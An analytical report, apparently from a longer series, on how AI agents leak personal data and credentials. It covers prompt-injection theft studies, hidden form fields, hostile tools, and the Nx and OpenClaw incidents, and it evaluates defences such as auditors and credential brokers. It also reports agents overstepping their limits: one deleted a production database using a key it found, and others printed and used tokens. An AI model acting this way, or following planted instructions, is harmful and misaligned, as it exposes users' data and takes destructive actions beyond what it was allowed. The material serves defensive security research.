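This formula overestimates how often repeated attacks succeed against Opus 4.5. With p at 4.7 per cent, it predicts 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after a hundred, but the test found 33.6 and 63 per cent. Evidently, almost every attempt failed in some test cases, while early attempts succeeded in others. Repeating an attack on one well-protected target is therefore less likely to work than the formula suggests. But an agent that reads widely keeps encountering new attacks in new situations, and it may handle a few of them badly.

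Most pages are harmless, so the number of hostile ones matters more than the total. Suppose Ruth's assistant reads 5,000 emails and web pages in a year, and five of them contain a competent injection. Opus 5's rate of 2.0 per cent is for 15 attempts, so the average chance for one attempt lies between 0.13 per cent (a fifteenth of 2.0) and 2.0 per cent. Over five hostile pages, that gives a risk of 0.7 to 10 per cent for the year. The true figure could be lower, because few real attackers write injections as well as Gray Swan's testers. If Ruth's assistant were Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, the chance of at least one of the five injections succeeding would be 62 per cent.

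The figure of five is invented, and nobody has good data on the real number. That number also depends on attackers, who choose where to put their text. EchoLeak used one email written to match many questions, and an attacker targeting Ruth could send her fifty emails.

An attacker who does not care whose data they get is more likely to succeed. If an email reaches 100,000 assistants with the resistance that Opus 5 showed in Gray Swan's test, between about 130 and 2,000 would follow its instructions. A mailing of that size might attract attention, and a vendor could then block it for everyone. But Willison points out that a model does not respond the same way every time, so a vendor learns very little if it tries the email once on its own assistant and nothing happens.

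## Personal data seen during a task, 2024 to 2026

An agent has to read about someone's life to book a doctor's appointment or dispute a bill for them. Much of what it reads is personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Information can fit this definition whether or not it is secret or embarrassing. Examples include a passport number and the fact that Ruth, the invented tenant, hopes to leave her flat by summer.

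The definition of personal data covers much more than the identifiers that filters look for. In the tenancy record that Omar's assistant fetched, a filter might recognise Ruth's email address, phone number and date of birth, but it would probably let through her income, her former employer and the missed payment on her credit check.

Some leaks are one-word answers, which contain no identifier for a filter to recognise. In *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza (2026) simulated assistants for services such as a hospital's patient portal. Each assistant held the records of three invented people and a rule that the logged-in user could receive only their own data. The attacker was an ordinary user asking about another patient. Apertus, an open Swiss model, correctly answered 93 per cent of yes-or-no questions about whether that patient had a particular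 diagnosis. Gemma 4 31B, Google's open model, answered "no" to almost all of the diagnosis questions, but it correctly answered 96 per cent of questions about whether the other patient was older than the user.

An agent's actions can also disclose personal data. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) includes a test attack that makes the agent call one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not, so anyone who can see the calls learns the diagnosis. *AgentTell* (2026) found that an agent's choice of link can reveal private facts about its user, even when the agent is instructed to protect the user's privacy. The user sees a completed task, often with a false assurance that their data stayed private.

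### Whose data agents see

A bank's agent may hold far more than account numbers. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) lists data such an agent could use, including past addresses, marital status, employment history, fingerprints, debts and the user's savings plans.

Much of the personal data in email concerns people other than the user. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recruiter who asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to update a hiring manager about a candidate. The agent finds a background check among the recruiter's files and passes on details that the manager did not need. The candidate had no control over what the agent could read.

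Health and shopping tasks expose other people in the same way. The test tasks in *GapLeak* (Cheong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) include a medical intake form and a product return. The agent can reach insurance papers and family members' details when working on the form, and the customer's order history, payment details and household contacts when handling the return. Similarly, the phone number of Ruth's guarantor enters the context whenever Omar's assistant looks up the tenancy.

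An agent can leak personal data it sees during a task in two ways. In theft, someone manipulates the agent to get the data. In oversharing, the agent discloses more than the task requires, with no attacker present, so blocking every planted instruction would not prevent it.

### The banking-agent experiment

In June 2025, Alizadeh and colleagues studied the theft of personal data using the AgentDojo test environment. Debenedetti and colleagues had released AgentDojo in 2024 with 97 user tasks and 629 security tests, set in office work, the chat service Slack, banking and travel. Each setting has simulated data and tools that can change it. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo places the attacker's text where an outsider's text would normally appear, such as in the body of an email or a file. When the agent has finished, a program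 rather than another language model checks the result, for example whether the agent sent an email or transferred money.

The banking setting has 11 tools and 16 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a text file or calculating the user's spending for a particular month. AgentDojo's existing data-theft attacks targeted information that arrived with the attacker's own content. Alizadeh and colleagues instead tried to steal whatever the agent had seen earlier in the task.

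The researchers planted a message that claimed to come from the user, addressed the model by name and asked it to email personal data to an outside address before continuing with the task. They had planned to use one message, but in early trials the word "password" made the models cautious, so they wrote four versions. These asked for the account balance and address, the balance and password, all three, or the password alone. With 16 tasks and four versions, each of the six models faced 64 tests.

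The average attack success rate was about 20 per cent for most models and 40 per cent for Llama-4. Success varied much more by type of data than these averages suggest. The version without the password succeeded in 93 per cent of tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 55 per cent on Llama-4. The request for the password alone failed every time on every model except Llama-4. If one version succeeds 93 per cent of the time on a model and the other three always fail, the average is only 23 per cent.

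Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that safety training has led models to protect data that looks highly sensitive. The refusals they quote fit this explanation. In one, the agent gives the balance and the city from the address, then declines to share the password because that would be a security risk. The agent had already followed the attacker's instruction, so it had flagged the password as dangerous to share without detecting the attack.

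Asking for the password together with milder details weakened this protection. When the message also asked for the balance, GPT-3.5 disclosed the password in 18.75 per cent of tests and Llama-4 in 12.5 per cent. When it asked for all three items, every model except GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disclosed the password in some tests. The researchers think the milder items make the warning signs less noticeable. The evidence for this is thin, because 18.75 per cent is only three tests out of 16, and GPT-3.5 disclosed the password when the message asked for one other item but not when it asked for two.

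A broader test makes it less likely that the models were reacting only to the word "password". The researchers listed highly sensitive data, such as social security, passport and card numbers, and less sensitive data, such as date of birth, marital status and account balance. Again, the models leaked the highly sensitive items more often when the request mixed them with less sensitive ones. A fraudster might rank the data differently, since a date of birth can help someone pass a bank's identity check.

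The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. For GPT-4o, the paper reports an attack success rate of 7.8 per cent in its test of defences and 16.8 per cent in its comparison of attack wordings, apparently for the same attack on the same 64 tests. The scoring program shown for the broader test also counts a detail as leaked if it appears in the agent's output, so some of the reported leaks may have been answers shown to the user, with no email sent to the attacker.

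Alizadeh and colleagues added 32 tasks to cover more of what a bank's customers ask for, and ran all 48 on GPT-4o. Attacks worked best when the user had asked for account details or a profile change, and less well when the user wanted to move money. A planted request to retrieve and send data resembles a data-retrieval task, which may make it harder for the model to distinguish the two. The table shows how four defences performed. "Ordinary tasks" is the share of tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack.

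| Defence on GPT-4o | Attack success, 16 tasks | Ordinary tasks, of 16 | Attack success, 48 tasks | Ordinary tasks, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 87.5% | 11.4% | 81.2% |
| Markers around tool outputs | 7.0% | 78.8% | 10.3% | 73.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 0% | 25.0% | 7.3% | 79.1% |
| Separate model that detects injections | 0% | 43.8% | 1.5% | 47.9% |
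| Only the tools needed for the task | 3.1% | 50.0% | 1.0% | 83.3% |

Repeating the user's request appeared to prevent every leak on the original tasks, but the agent completed only a quarter of them, which gave it few chances to leak. On the larger set of tasks, the agent with this defense worked normally and leaked again. Restricting the agent's tools worked best on the larger set, although it halted half of the original tasks.

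### Does the gap persist in newer models?

All six models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on 2026 models. Researchers still test whether attackers can steal the same kinds of data. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses AgentDojo to test attacks meant to steal a password, a passport number, an account balance or a social security number. Under the default system prompt, none of the attacks tried on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded. But the agent had often put off financial tasks whose details were unclear, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. A success rate of zero can mean that an agent resisted the attacks or that it did not get far enough in its tasks to leak anything.

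Payment agents can still confuse one customer with another. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an agent that used Google's Agent Payments Protocol exposed another user's data in two of ten trials in which an attacker typed instructions claiming a different identity.

The best recent evidence on which types of data agents leak comes from AgentCIScope, which tested them without an attacker. Guo and colleagues ran 12 agents on 936 tasks involving applications such as email, documents and calendars. The agents leaked personal preferences in 84.7 per cent of cases and booking details in 76.5 per cent, compared with 29.4 per cent for social security numbers and 17.1 per cent for credit card information. Alizadeh and colleagues found the same ordering.

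Guo and colleagues made the tasks difficult by having a language model rewrite the instructions to encourage agents to include too much, for instance by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own. The rewritten instructions were not allowed to ask for protected information, but the rates are still too high to represent everyday use. The comparison between types of information is more useful. However, a preference or booking looks relevant to a briefing much more often than a card number does, so the gap may partly reflect what seemed useful and not only what the models treat as sensitive.

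### Theft through web forms

Web agents enter personal data into forms as part of their job. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a compromised website could make an agent type that data in the wrong place. The researchers selected 177 steps involving personal data from recorded tasks on real websites. They added an invisible field to each page, with a note presenting it as the right place for the data. The page sent whatever the agent typed there to the attacker, then removed the field so the agent could continue the task.

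With GPT-4V, the attack succeeded in up to 70 per cent of steps. It worked best when the false field was just above the real one and closely resembled it. With the same kind of field at the very bottom of the page, it succeeded in only 4 per cent of steps. A standard malware scanner flagged none of the altered pages, and warnings in the system prompt barely changed the results.

An attacker who controls a page can also steal what people type into its ordinary fields, so the 70 per cent figure doesn't measure how much risk the agent adds. The attack on the user's whole request is better evidence of that risk, because a person never types that request on the page. A request to book a flight may include the reason for the trip as well as the user's email address. Liao and colleagues got the entire request in up to 16 per cent of steps, but only after making the planted text faintly visible,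 because GPT-4V planned its next action from a screenshot.

GapLeak shows that a website can now obtain extra data with neither invisible fields nor planted commands. A dishonest shop can simply ask for it on its returns form and suggest that more detail will speed things up. Cheong and colleagues tested this with invented users and six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Their disclosure score combines how many categories of sensitive data the agent submits with how serious they are:

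OD = (B + V) / 2

B is the percentage of categories disclosed, and V is the same percentage weighted by sensitivity. If four categories have weights 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the agent discloses only the one with weight 2, B is 25, V is 40 and the score is 32.5.

On an ordinary returns form, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.6 and GPT-5.4 scored zero. When the form encouraged extra detail, their scores rose to 91.9 and 85.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini stayed at zero, but the score covers only completed tasks, and they completed six, two and one of their ten attempts, respectively.

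The researchers also tested forms that require a detail the user did not provide. A person might leave the field blank, but an agent may search the user's account for the detail and bring other private data into its context. In the returns task, the missing detail raised Claude Haiku 4.5's disclosure score from zero to 58.1. Cheong and colleagues call such gaps the main cause of the leaks, but their results varied by task. In job applications, three models invented an email address instead of looking for the real one, and in travel bookings, several models disclosed more when no detail was missing.

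Unauthorised disclosure averaged about 37 per cent across the study. When agents were instructed to use only certain sources, disclosures still occurred in 77 per cent of completed tasks, and the completion rate dropped to 30 per cent. Checking each field just before submission removed more than 96 per cent of the disclosures without further reducing completion. At that point, the software can compare what the agent is about to send with what the task needs.

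GapLeak also found disclosures on the honest versions of its websites. In the medical task, agents disclosed nearly all the available information about family members whether or not the site encouraged it. Cheong and colleagues count every optional field as unauthorised. This is a strict standard because many patients would willingly name an emergency contact. But the relatives had not agreed to the disclosure, and on the honest sites no attacker had asked for the information.

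### Oversharing without an attacker

*SPILLage* (2026) points out that an agent can overshare on the web through what it clicks as well as what it types. A thief may benefit, because they can read a private detail in an agent's public post without carrying out an attack.

*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents reveal private information that a task doesn't require, using working copies of a shop, the forum Reddit and the programming site GitLab. Each of the 246 tasks comes with a conversation, email thread or note containing both useful and irrelevant private information. In one example, the user wants a comment on a colleague's code, and the conversation also mentions someone's upcoming absence. The agent approves the code and announces the absence in the same comment.

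The leakage rate was 36 per cent for GPT-4o, 46 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 10 per cent for an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most leaks occurred when agents wrote long texts. At least one model leaked data in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a Reddit post, but in only one of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A system prompt with examples of what to leave out reduced GPT-4o's leakage rate to 8.5 per cent, but also reduced the share of tasks it completed from 45.5 to 41.5 per cent.

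Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that models protect privacy less well than their answers about it suggest. Their comparison contains an error, because the figures given as the agents' privacy scores match the task completion rates in their main results. With the correct scores, the conclusion holds for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o gave the right answer about sharing data 92 per cent of the time but protected the data in only 64 per cent of tasks. GPT-4 Turbo did about equally well on both measures, and the two Llama models did better during tasks than when asked.

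Oversharing remains common in newer models. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) gave agents 389 tasks using real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented data. Agents leaked data in 33 per cent of tasks with GPT-5.4, the lowest rate, and 59 per cent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the highest. Under AgentCIScope's harder instructions, rates ranged from 32.5 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The three studies used different tasks, so these numbers cannot show whether agents have improved since 2025.

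In AgentPrivArena, the agent often has to read the protected data because it is in the same email or page as information the task requires. Wang and Zhang therefore added an auditor, a second model that checks each outgoing message and can pass it, block it or replace a detail with something more general. They compared three questions the auditor could use to judge a message. The table gives the average across five agents.

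| Protection | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| System prompt that asks the agent to respect privacy | 43.0% | 2.64 |
| Auditor: does this identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Auditor: does the task need this fact? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Auditor: is it appropriate to tell this recipient, for this purpose? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

Of the auditor's three questions, the one about identifying information was the least effective. The most effective one takes account of the recipient, which a list of forbidden data types cannot do. For example, Ruth's bank may need to know her income, but her landlord would use it to bargain. Even with that question, the agents leaked something in more than one task in six. The auditor was also a capable language model, GPT-5.4, so using it made each task more expensive.

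### Personal data in reasoning text

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can repeat personal data that the answer leaves out. An app may display or log the reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied this with 20 invented user profiles of 26 items each. They asked models whether to share particular items in eight situations, such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment.

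Green and colleagues told the models to use placeholders in their reasoning instead of the real data. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1 per cent of cases or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5 per cent. Between 19 and 78 per cent of the reasoning texts contained real private data, depending on the model. In most of the leaks they examined by hand, the model had recalled the item itself. For example, when working out whether a restaurant needs the user's age, a model would first write down the age.

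When the researchers extended the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers that protected private data rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of reasoning texts that used such data rose by about 12. In a quarter of cases, a simple injection that asked for the reasoning recovered at least one private item that an attack on the prompt had missed.

When software replaced each item of personal data in the reasoning with a placeholder before the model answered, privacy improved by about 3 points on average, but the models shared about 8 points less of the data that the task needed. Green and colleagues found that answers leaked data most often because the model misunderstood the situation. In 16 per cent of cases, the model decided that the item was less sensitive than others, which could help explain why the banking agents gave away balances more readily than passwords.

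The study covered only open models because many commercial services hide the full reasoning. The newest follow-up, by Otroshi Shahreza, also covered only open models, and it tested chat assistants rather than agents that use tools. Across four model families, 3 to 49 per cent of complete replies disclosed other people's records in the reasoning but not in the answer. For Qwen3 8B, turning reasoning on reduced leaks in the answer from 55 to 42 per cent, but 65 per cent of replies then leaked something in the answer, the reasoning or both. An instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference.

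Some systems also keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. Otroshi Shahreza removed the other patient's record after the first reply, then asked the model what it had found. In 8 of 57 conversations, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record from the copy in its earlier reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning and then deleting it would prevent these leaks, but the reasoning can still affect the answer in revealing ways. When a user asked whether another patient had a mental health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B checked the record before deciding whether to refuse. It refused for 75 per cent of patients who had such a diagnosis and 25 per cent of those who did not. If half of all patients have one, a refusal raises the chance that this patient does from 50 to 75 per cent.

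## Passwords, keys and tokens, 2025 to 2026

Before Omar's assistant can look up Ruth's tenancy, it has to give the agency's database a credential, which is a password, key or token that grants access to a system. Most agents depend on several. An API key identifies a customer or program to an online service. An access token lets a program act for a particular user, often for a limited time. A connection string contains a database's address, usually with a user name and password. A session cookie is a piece of text that a browser sends to a website to show that it has already logged in.

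Most credentials work for anyone who presents them. A copy of Ruth's tenancy record gives a thief only her details as they were that day, but a thief who copies the connection string can read every tenant's record, including those the agent never opened, and can come back next month for new ones. The string keeps working after the conversation ends, until the agency notices the theft and changes the password. A stolen token can also give access to systems beyond the agent. In August 2025, thieves used tokens from the Drift chat agent to copy data from its customers' Salesforce accounts.

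### Where agents keep credentials

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has three techniques for taking credentials from different parts of an agent's surroundings, including AML.T0083, which covers the agent's configuration. MITRE notes that developers often keep keys in less protected places than secure vaults for convenience. GitGuardian, a company that scans for exposed credentials, found 24,008 of them in public configuration files for MCP and verified that 2,117 still worked. Some quickstart guides tell developers to paste keys straight into these files.

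Developers also put keys in the instruction files they write for agents. Radware's *The New .env* reports finding keys for Google's Gemini, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, as well as database connection strings with passwords. In two thirds of the projects that leaked a credential this way, the credential did not appear in any other documentation, which suggests that developers give agents credentials they know to leave out of documentation for people. Agents load these files into the context, so anyone who extracts the prompt can also get the keys. This is one reason OWASP advises developers to keep passwords out of system prompts.

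Developers can save keys in configuration files without noticing. Claude Code prompts the user for approval before it runs a command. If the user chooses not to be asked again, it saves the command, including any key in it, in a hidden settings file. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes how the security company Lakera found such keys in published software in April. In November another company, Apiiro, reported the same problem on GitHub. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) lists 1,122 credentials in the local settings files and 1,160 in other places, including saved chats with agents. Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, gives a total higher than the sum of these two figures, across 1,994 repositories.

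Many developers keep keys in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the developer's own code runs in that environment. But an agent that can run commands can print every variable at once. The values often come from a .env file in the project folder, and Docker describes how an agent may open this file just to find a key's name. This puts the live key in the agent's context, and the agent can then copy it into a test or a published file.

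Developers published about 29 million credentials on GitHub in 2025, 34 per cent more than the year before, and code written with AI assistance leaked them at about twice the usual rate. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) classes this as an incident in which harm has already occurred. The AI tools may not have caused the difference, because people who code with them may also build more software that needs keys.

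Tools can also put keys into the context. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 agent skills (packaged instructions and scripts) from a marketplace with ten times as many, and found credential leaks in 520. Most of the leaks came from carelessness, and 1,007 of the 1,371 flaws caused by carelessness were debugging messages. A programmer might print a key to check that it has loaded, expecting only the person at the screen to see it, but an agent's software copies the message into the context, where a later question can retrieve it. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) found that 1,317 of 10,655 MCP servers (12.4 per cent) had code that risked leaking private information.

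The other two ATLAS techniques cover credentials that people leave in ordinary writing. MITRE's *RAG Credential Harvesting* (AML.T0082) covers passwords in internal documents that end up in a retrieval store. *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* (AML.T0098) covers credentials in the mail, chat, notes and code that an agent reaches through its tools. The access key in the Slack AI demonstration came from a private channel, and the caretaker's email to Ruth contained the code for the street door.

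Agents also leave transcripts on the user's computer, and a key can remain in them long after the task has ended. In August 2026 the security company SpecterOps released a tool that helps teams who test companies' defences find these transcripts and the agents' settings. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) argues that both deserve the same monitoring as better-known targets, because they can show an intruder what the user is working on and which systems the agent can reach.

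### What hostile tools take

A hostile tool can steal credentials more easily than a conversation, because it can usually open the files that hold them. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalTool*, published in February, list 13 things such a tool could do. Four of them damage data or bring in hostile code, and another four slow the agent down or lock its files. The remaining five violate confidentiality:

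- sending the user's prompt and the agent's record of steps to the attacker, if the agent passes them to the tool
- saving the same material in a local file for later collection
- sending out files that hold the agent's memory, documents or credentials
- searching the .env file for credentials
- using the credentials it finds to make requests to outside services, which can run up the victim's bill

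The researchers had language models write the hostile tools. A program ran each tool in a test environment, and the model tried again if the tool did not work or was too similar to an earlier one. This produced 100 working tools for each behaviour, or 1,300 in total. The models' safety training did not prevent them from writing the tools. On commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, each working tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 cents. The researchers then hid the hostile code in 5,727 real tools. They ran 130 of these by hand, and all 130 still did their advertised job.

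The table shows how well six scanners detected the tools that search for credentials. The last column combines the study's results for 1,147 repositories of harmless tools.

| Scanner | Missed, standalone tool | Missed, hidden in a real tool | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 61% | 17% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 97% | 90% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 84% | 71% | 36% |
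| Tencent A.I.G | 51% | 67% | 38% |
| Bandit | 11% | 5% | 63% |
| All six together | 8% | 4% | 66% |

Bandit caught most of the hostile tools, but it also flagged almost two thirds of the harmless repositories, so a marketplace that relied on it would have to review most of its catalogue by hand. Harmless tools often read the .env file too, because their own keys are there. The study counted a tool as a successful credential searcher if it read the file, even if it did not send the contents anywhere. A complete theft might be easier to detect. Cisco's scanner, for example, missed only 1 per cent of the standalone tools that then used the stolen credentials.

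MalTool measures what attackers could build cheaply. Chen and colleagues give some idea of what attackers have already built. Their sample contained 83 deliberately malicious skills, or about one in 200, and the marketplace removed all of them. The count doesn't measure how many people had installed the skills or what they lost.

### Agents that go looking for a key

An agent can expose credentials even when no one attacks it. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported such a case for TechRadar on 22 November. During a routine code review, a coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's variables and exposed live passwords. The leak included production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and it later acknowledged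 the leak.

TechRadar tagged the story with AI Scout, the name of a product from the security company NordLayer, which suggests but does not confirm that the story came from NordLayer. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes AI Scout as a single view of a company's AI tools, prompts and agents, so NordLayer would have had a commercial interest in the story. The word "leaked" is also ambiguous. Passwords that enter a model's context may reach the model's provider and several logs, which is reason enough to change them, but it does not mean that a thief has them. The case is best treated as an exposure with no confirmed theft.

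The behaviour is believable because a better-identified case began in a similar way. In spring 2026 a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a software company, when it ran into a credential error. According to NHI Mgmt Group, it searched its workspace for a usable key and found an API token that also worked outside the test environment. *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent* (Alger, 2026) reports, from the founder's account, that the agent then deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. A user of Google's Antigravity agent complained on a Google forum that it had exposed locally stored tokens for several Telegram bots by printing them, and had then used them to contact Telegram. Nobody stole anything in either case, but both agents acted as if being able to read a key meant they could use it.

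### The Nx compromise, August 2025

The best-documented theft involving installed agents began when an attacker stole the token that the developers of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript software, used to publish new versions. The attacker then published versions that contained malware. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists them with a severity of 9.6 out of 10.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives the most detailed account of the malware, which collected environment variables and tokens for GitHub and npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages. It published them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account, so the attacker needed no server, but anyone else could copy the secrets too. The malware also checked for command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it ran the agent with permission checks turned off and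 asked it to list files that might be worth stealing.

Wiz's data suggest that the agents contributed little to the attack, although Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes them as doing "the heavy lifting". About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and one version of the attacker's prompt, which presented the search as an authorised security test, led to refusals. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files. In all, the agents helped to steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid credentials in the 20,000 files taken this way, compared with a reported total of more than 2,000 for the whole attack. Ordinary code that searched the usual places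 found most of that total.

Wiz counted more than 1,700 users whose credentials became public. GitGuardian counted 1,346 repositories created by the malware and found at least one credential in 1,079 of them. The counts differ partly because Wiz counted users and GitGuardian counted repositories, and some victims ran the malware more than once. The attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These belonged to at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them organisations. That account total is the most reliable count of victims whose credentials someone used. A few days later, someone used two compromised user accounts to publish more than 500 repositories belonging to a single organisation.

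GitHub took down the first batch of repositories quickly, but this did not revoke the tokens in them. More than 24 hours later, almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked, and almost 80 per cent worked on the evening of the following day. The share fell to about 5 per cent only after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk. Wiz notified more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority had not known they were affected.

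### OpenClaw and later thefts

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported one confirmed case of malware copying files from OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Paubox, summarising BleepingComputer's coverage, dates the theft to 13 February and says the malware took a token for connecting to the assistant, the keys that identify the user's device, and memory files that included logs of the user's daily activities. If the thief could reach the assistant over the network, the token might let them give it instructions.

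The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware in the OpenClaw theft was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have used since 2018, and that it had no special component for OpenClaw. It collected any file or folder whose name suggested something valuable, so it could take an agent's credentials without being designed to. Hudson Rock did give OpenClaw's folder as an example of the names it looked for, so the theft may not have been pure chance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* concludes that criminals appear to be actively hunting for such files, but one infection is little evidence for that.

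Attackers who did not target agents have stolen more credentials. GitGuardian analysed 6,943 machines infected in Shai-Hulud 2, a later attack on software packages, and found 33,185 different credentials, or almost five per machine. Most of the machines were servers that build and test software automatically.

In April 2026 an intruder reached the web hosting company Vercel through an AI tool, according to Entelligence's *How an AI Tool Triggered the Vercel Security Breach*. Vercel said that environment variables were exposed unless customers had marked them as sensitive. These variables can include API keys and database passwords. Entelligence is a software vendor that was not involved in the breach, so its account of how the intruder got in needs more support than Vercel's statement about the variables.

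### Keys an agent can use but not read

An agent needs to use a key, for example to get an answer from a database, but the model doesn't need to see the key itself. Relying on the model to keep it secret is risky. Alizadeh and colleagues tested banking agents that usually refused to reveal a password, but Okta's *Phishing the agent* reports less consistent behaviour from OpenClaw agents. Some revealed secrets from prompts or configuration files, while one became so cautious that it refused to answer basic questions.

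A credential broker keeps an agent's keys in separate software. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, describe one made by their employer, Corvic. The agent receives only the name of a connection, such as "GitHub". When it sends a request, software outside the agent's environment checks the destination, adds the key if the request is going to GitHub's official address, and forwards it. The agent gets the reply, but the key never enters its context, so a prompt injection cannot make the model repeat the key, and a hostile tool in the same environment will not find it in a file.

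The researchers ran 16 checks in September 2026, and the broker passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the agent's code supplied no key. The researchers found no credentials in the environment variables or in 12 common file locations. They also sent requests to three websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, and the copies contained no key. A connection to an economic data service failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request, but the error leaked nothing.

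The test was small, and the company that sells the product ran it. It did not cover redirects or approved sites that an attacker has compromised, and in EchoLeak the data left through an approved service. Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats before and after adding the broker, on a scale where 25 is the worst. The rating for secrets pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but indirect prompt injection fell only to 12, and connections with excessive permissions fell from 20 to 15. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, but the ordering makes sense. An agent like the one at PocketOS could still delete a database through a broker if the connection allowed deletion. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, and human approval before anything is deleted.

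A broker also protects only the keys that someone has moved into it. In the Nx attack, the malware took GitHub tokens that developers kept on their computers for their own work, and a broker for their agents would not have protected those tokens. If Omar's agency used a broker, an attacker who took control of his assistant could still look up tenants while he had control, but could not steal the database password and use it later.

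## Data that nobody has marked as sensitive

A credential broker can protect the password to Omar's database because someone decided the password was secret. Nobody has made that decision about most of what an agent reads. Ruth's remark to her sister, for example, is ordinary data, meaning it has no sensitivity label and matches no known pattern, such as the format of a card number.

A thief can use ordinary data in at least four ways. They can combine scattered details to identify a person, or use software to infer facts from those details that the person never wrote down. They can make a fraudulent message more convincing by mentioning something the recipient is currently dealing with. They can also search the text for passwords, which people often paste into it.

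### Details that identify someone together

Two sexes, 365 birthdays and roughly 80 birth years make 58,400 combinations. In a city of 100,000 people, the average number of residents per combination is

100,000 ÷ (2 × 365 × 80) ≈ 1.7

A thief who knows a resident's sex and full date of birth therefore has very few people left to check. If n residents are spread at random across the combinations of sex and birth date, the chance that a particular resident's combination is unique is about e^(−n/58,400). That is 18 per cent in this city and 87 per cent in a district of 8,000.

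The privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found the same 87 per cent for the whole US population, using ZIP code, birth date and gender. The exact match is a coincidence, because ZIP codes vary in size. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites this result and two later ones. In one, four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. In the other, a few film preferences could link anonymous Netflix ratings to a public profile on the film site IMDb.

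A filter might recognise a date of birth, but a thief can identify someone from other details. Suppose a thief steals a note written by someone in a city of 100,000 people, and learns from it only that the writer is a woman who rents her home, lost her job in November and pays £1,150 a month in rent. If half the residents are women, a third rent, one in 300 lost a job that month and one in 50 tenants pay exactly that rent, then 100,000 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/300 × 1/50, or about 1.1 people, fit the description. These fractions are invented, and multiplying them assumes that they are independent, which they probably aren't. But even if five people fit, a thief could check them all in an afternoon.

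### Facts that nobody wrote down

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer personal attributes such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time. The clues were often incidental. For example, someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne. A skilled investigator could spot the same clues, but a model can read thousands of people's comments for very little money.

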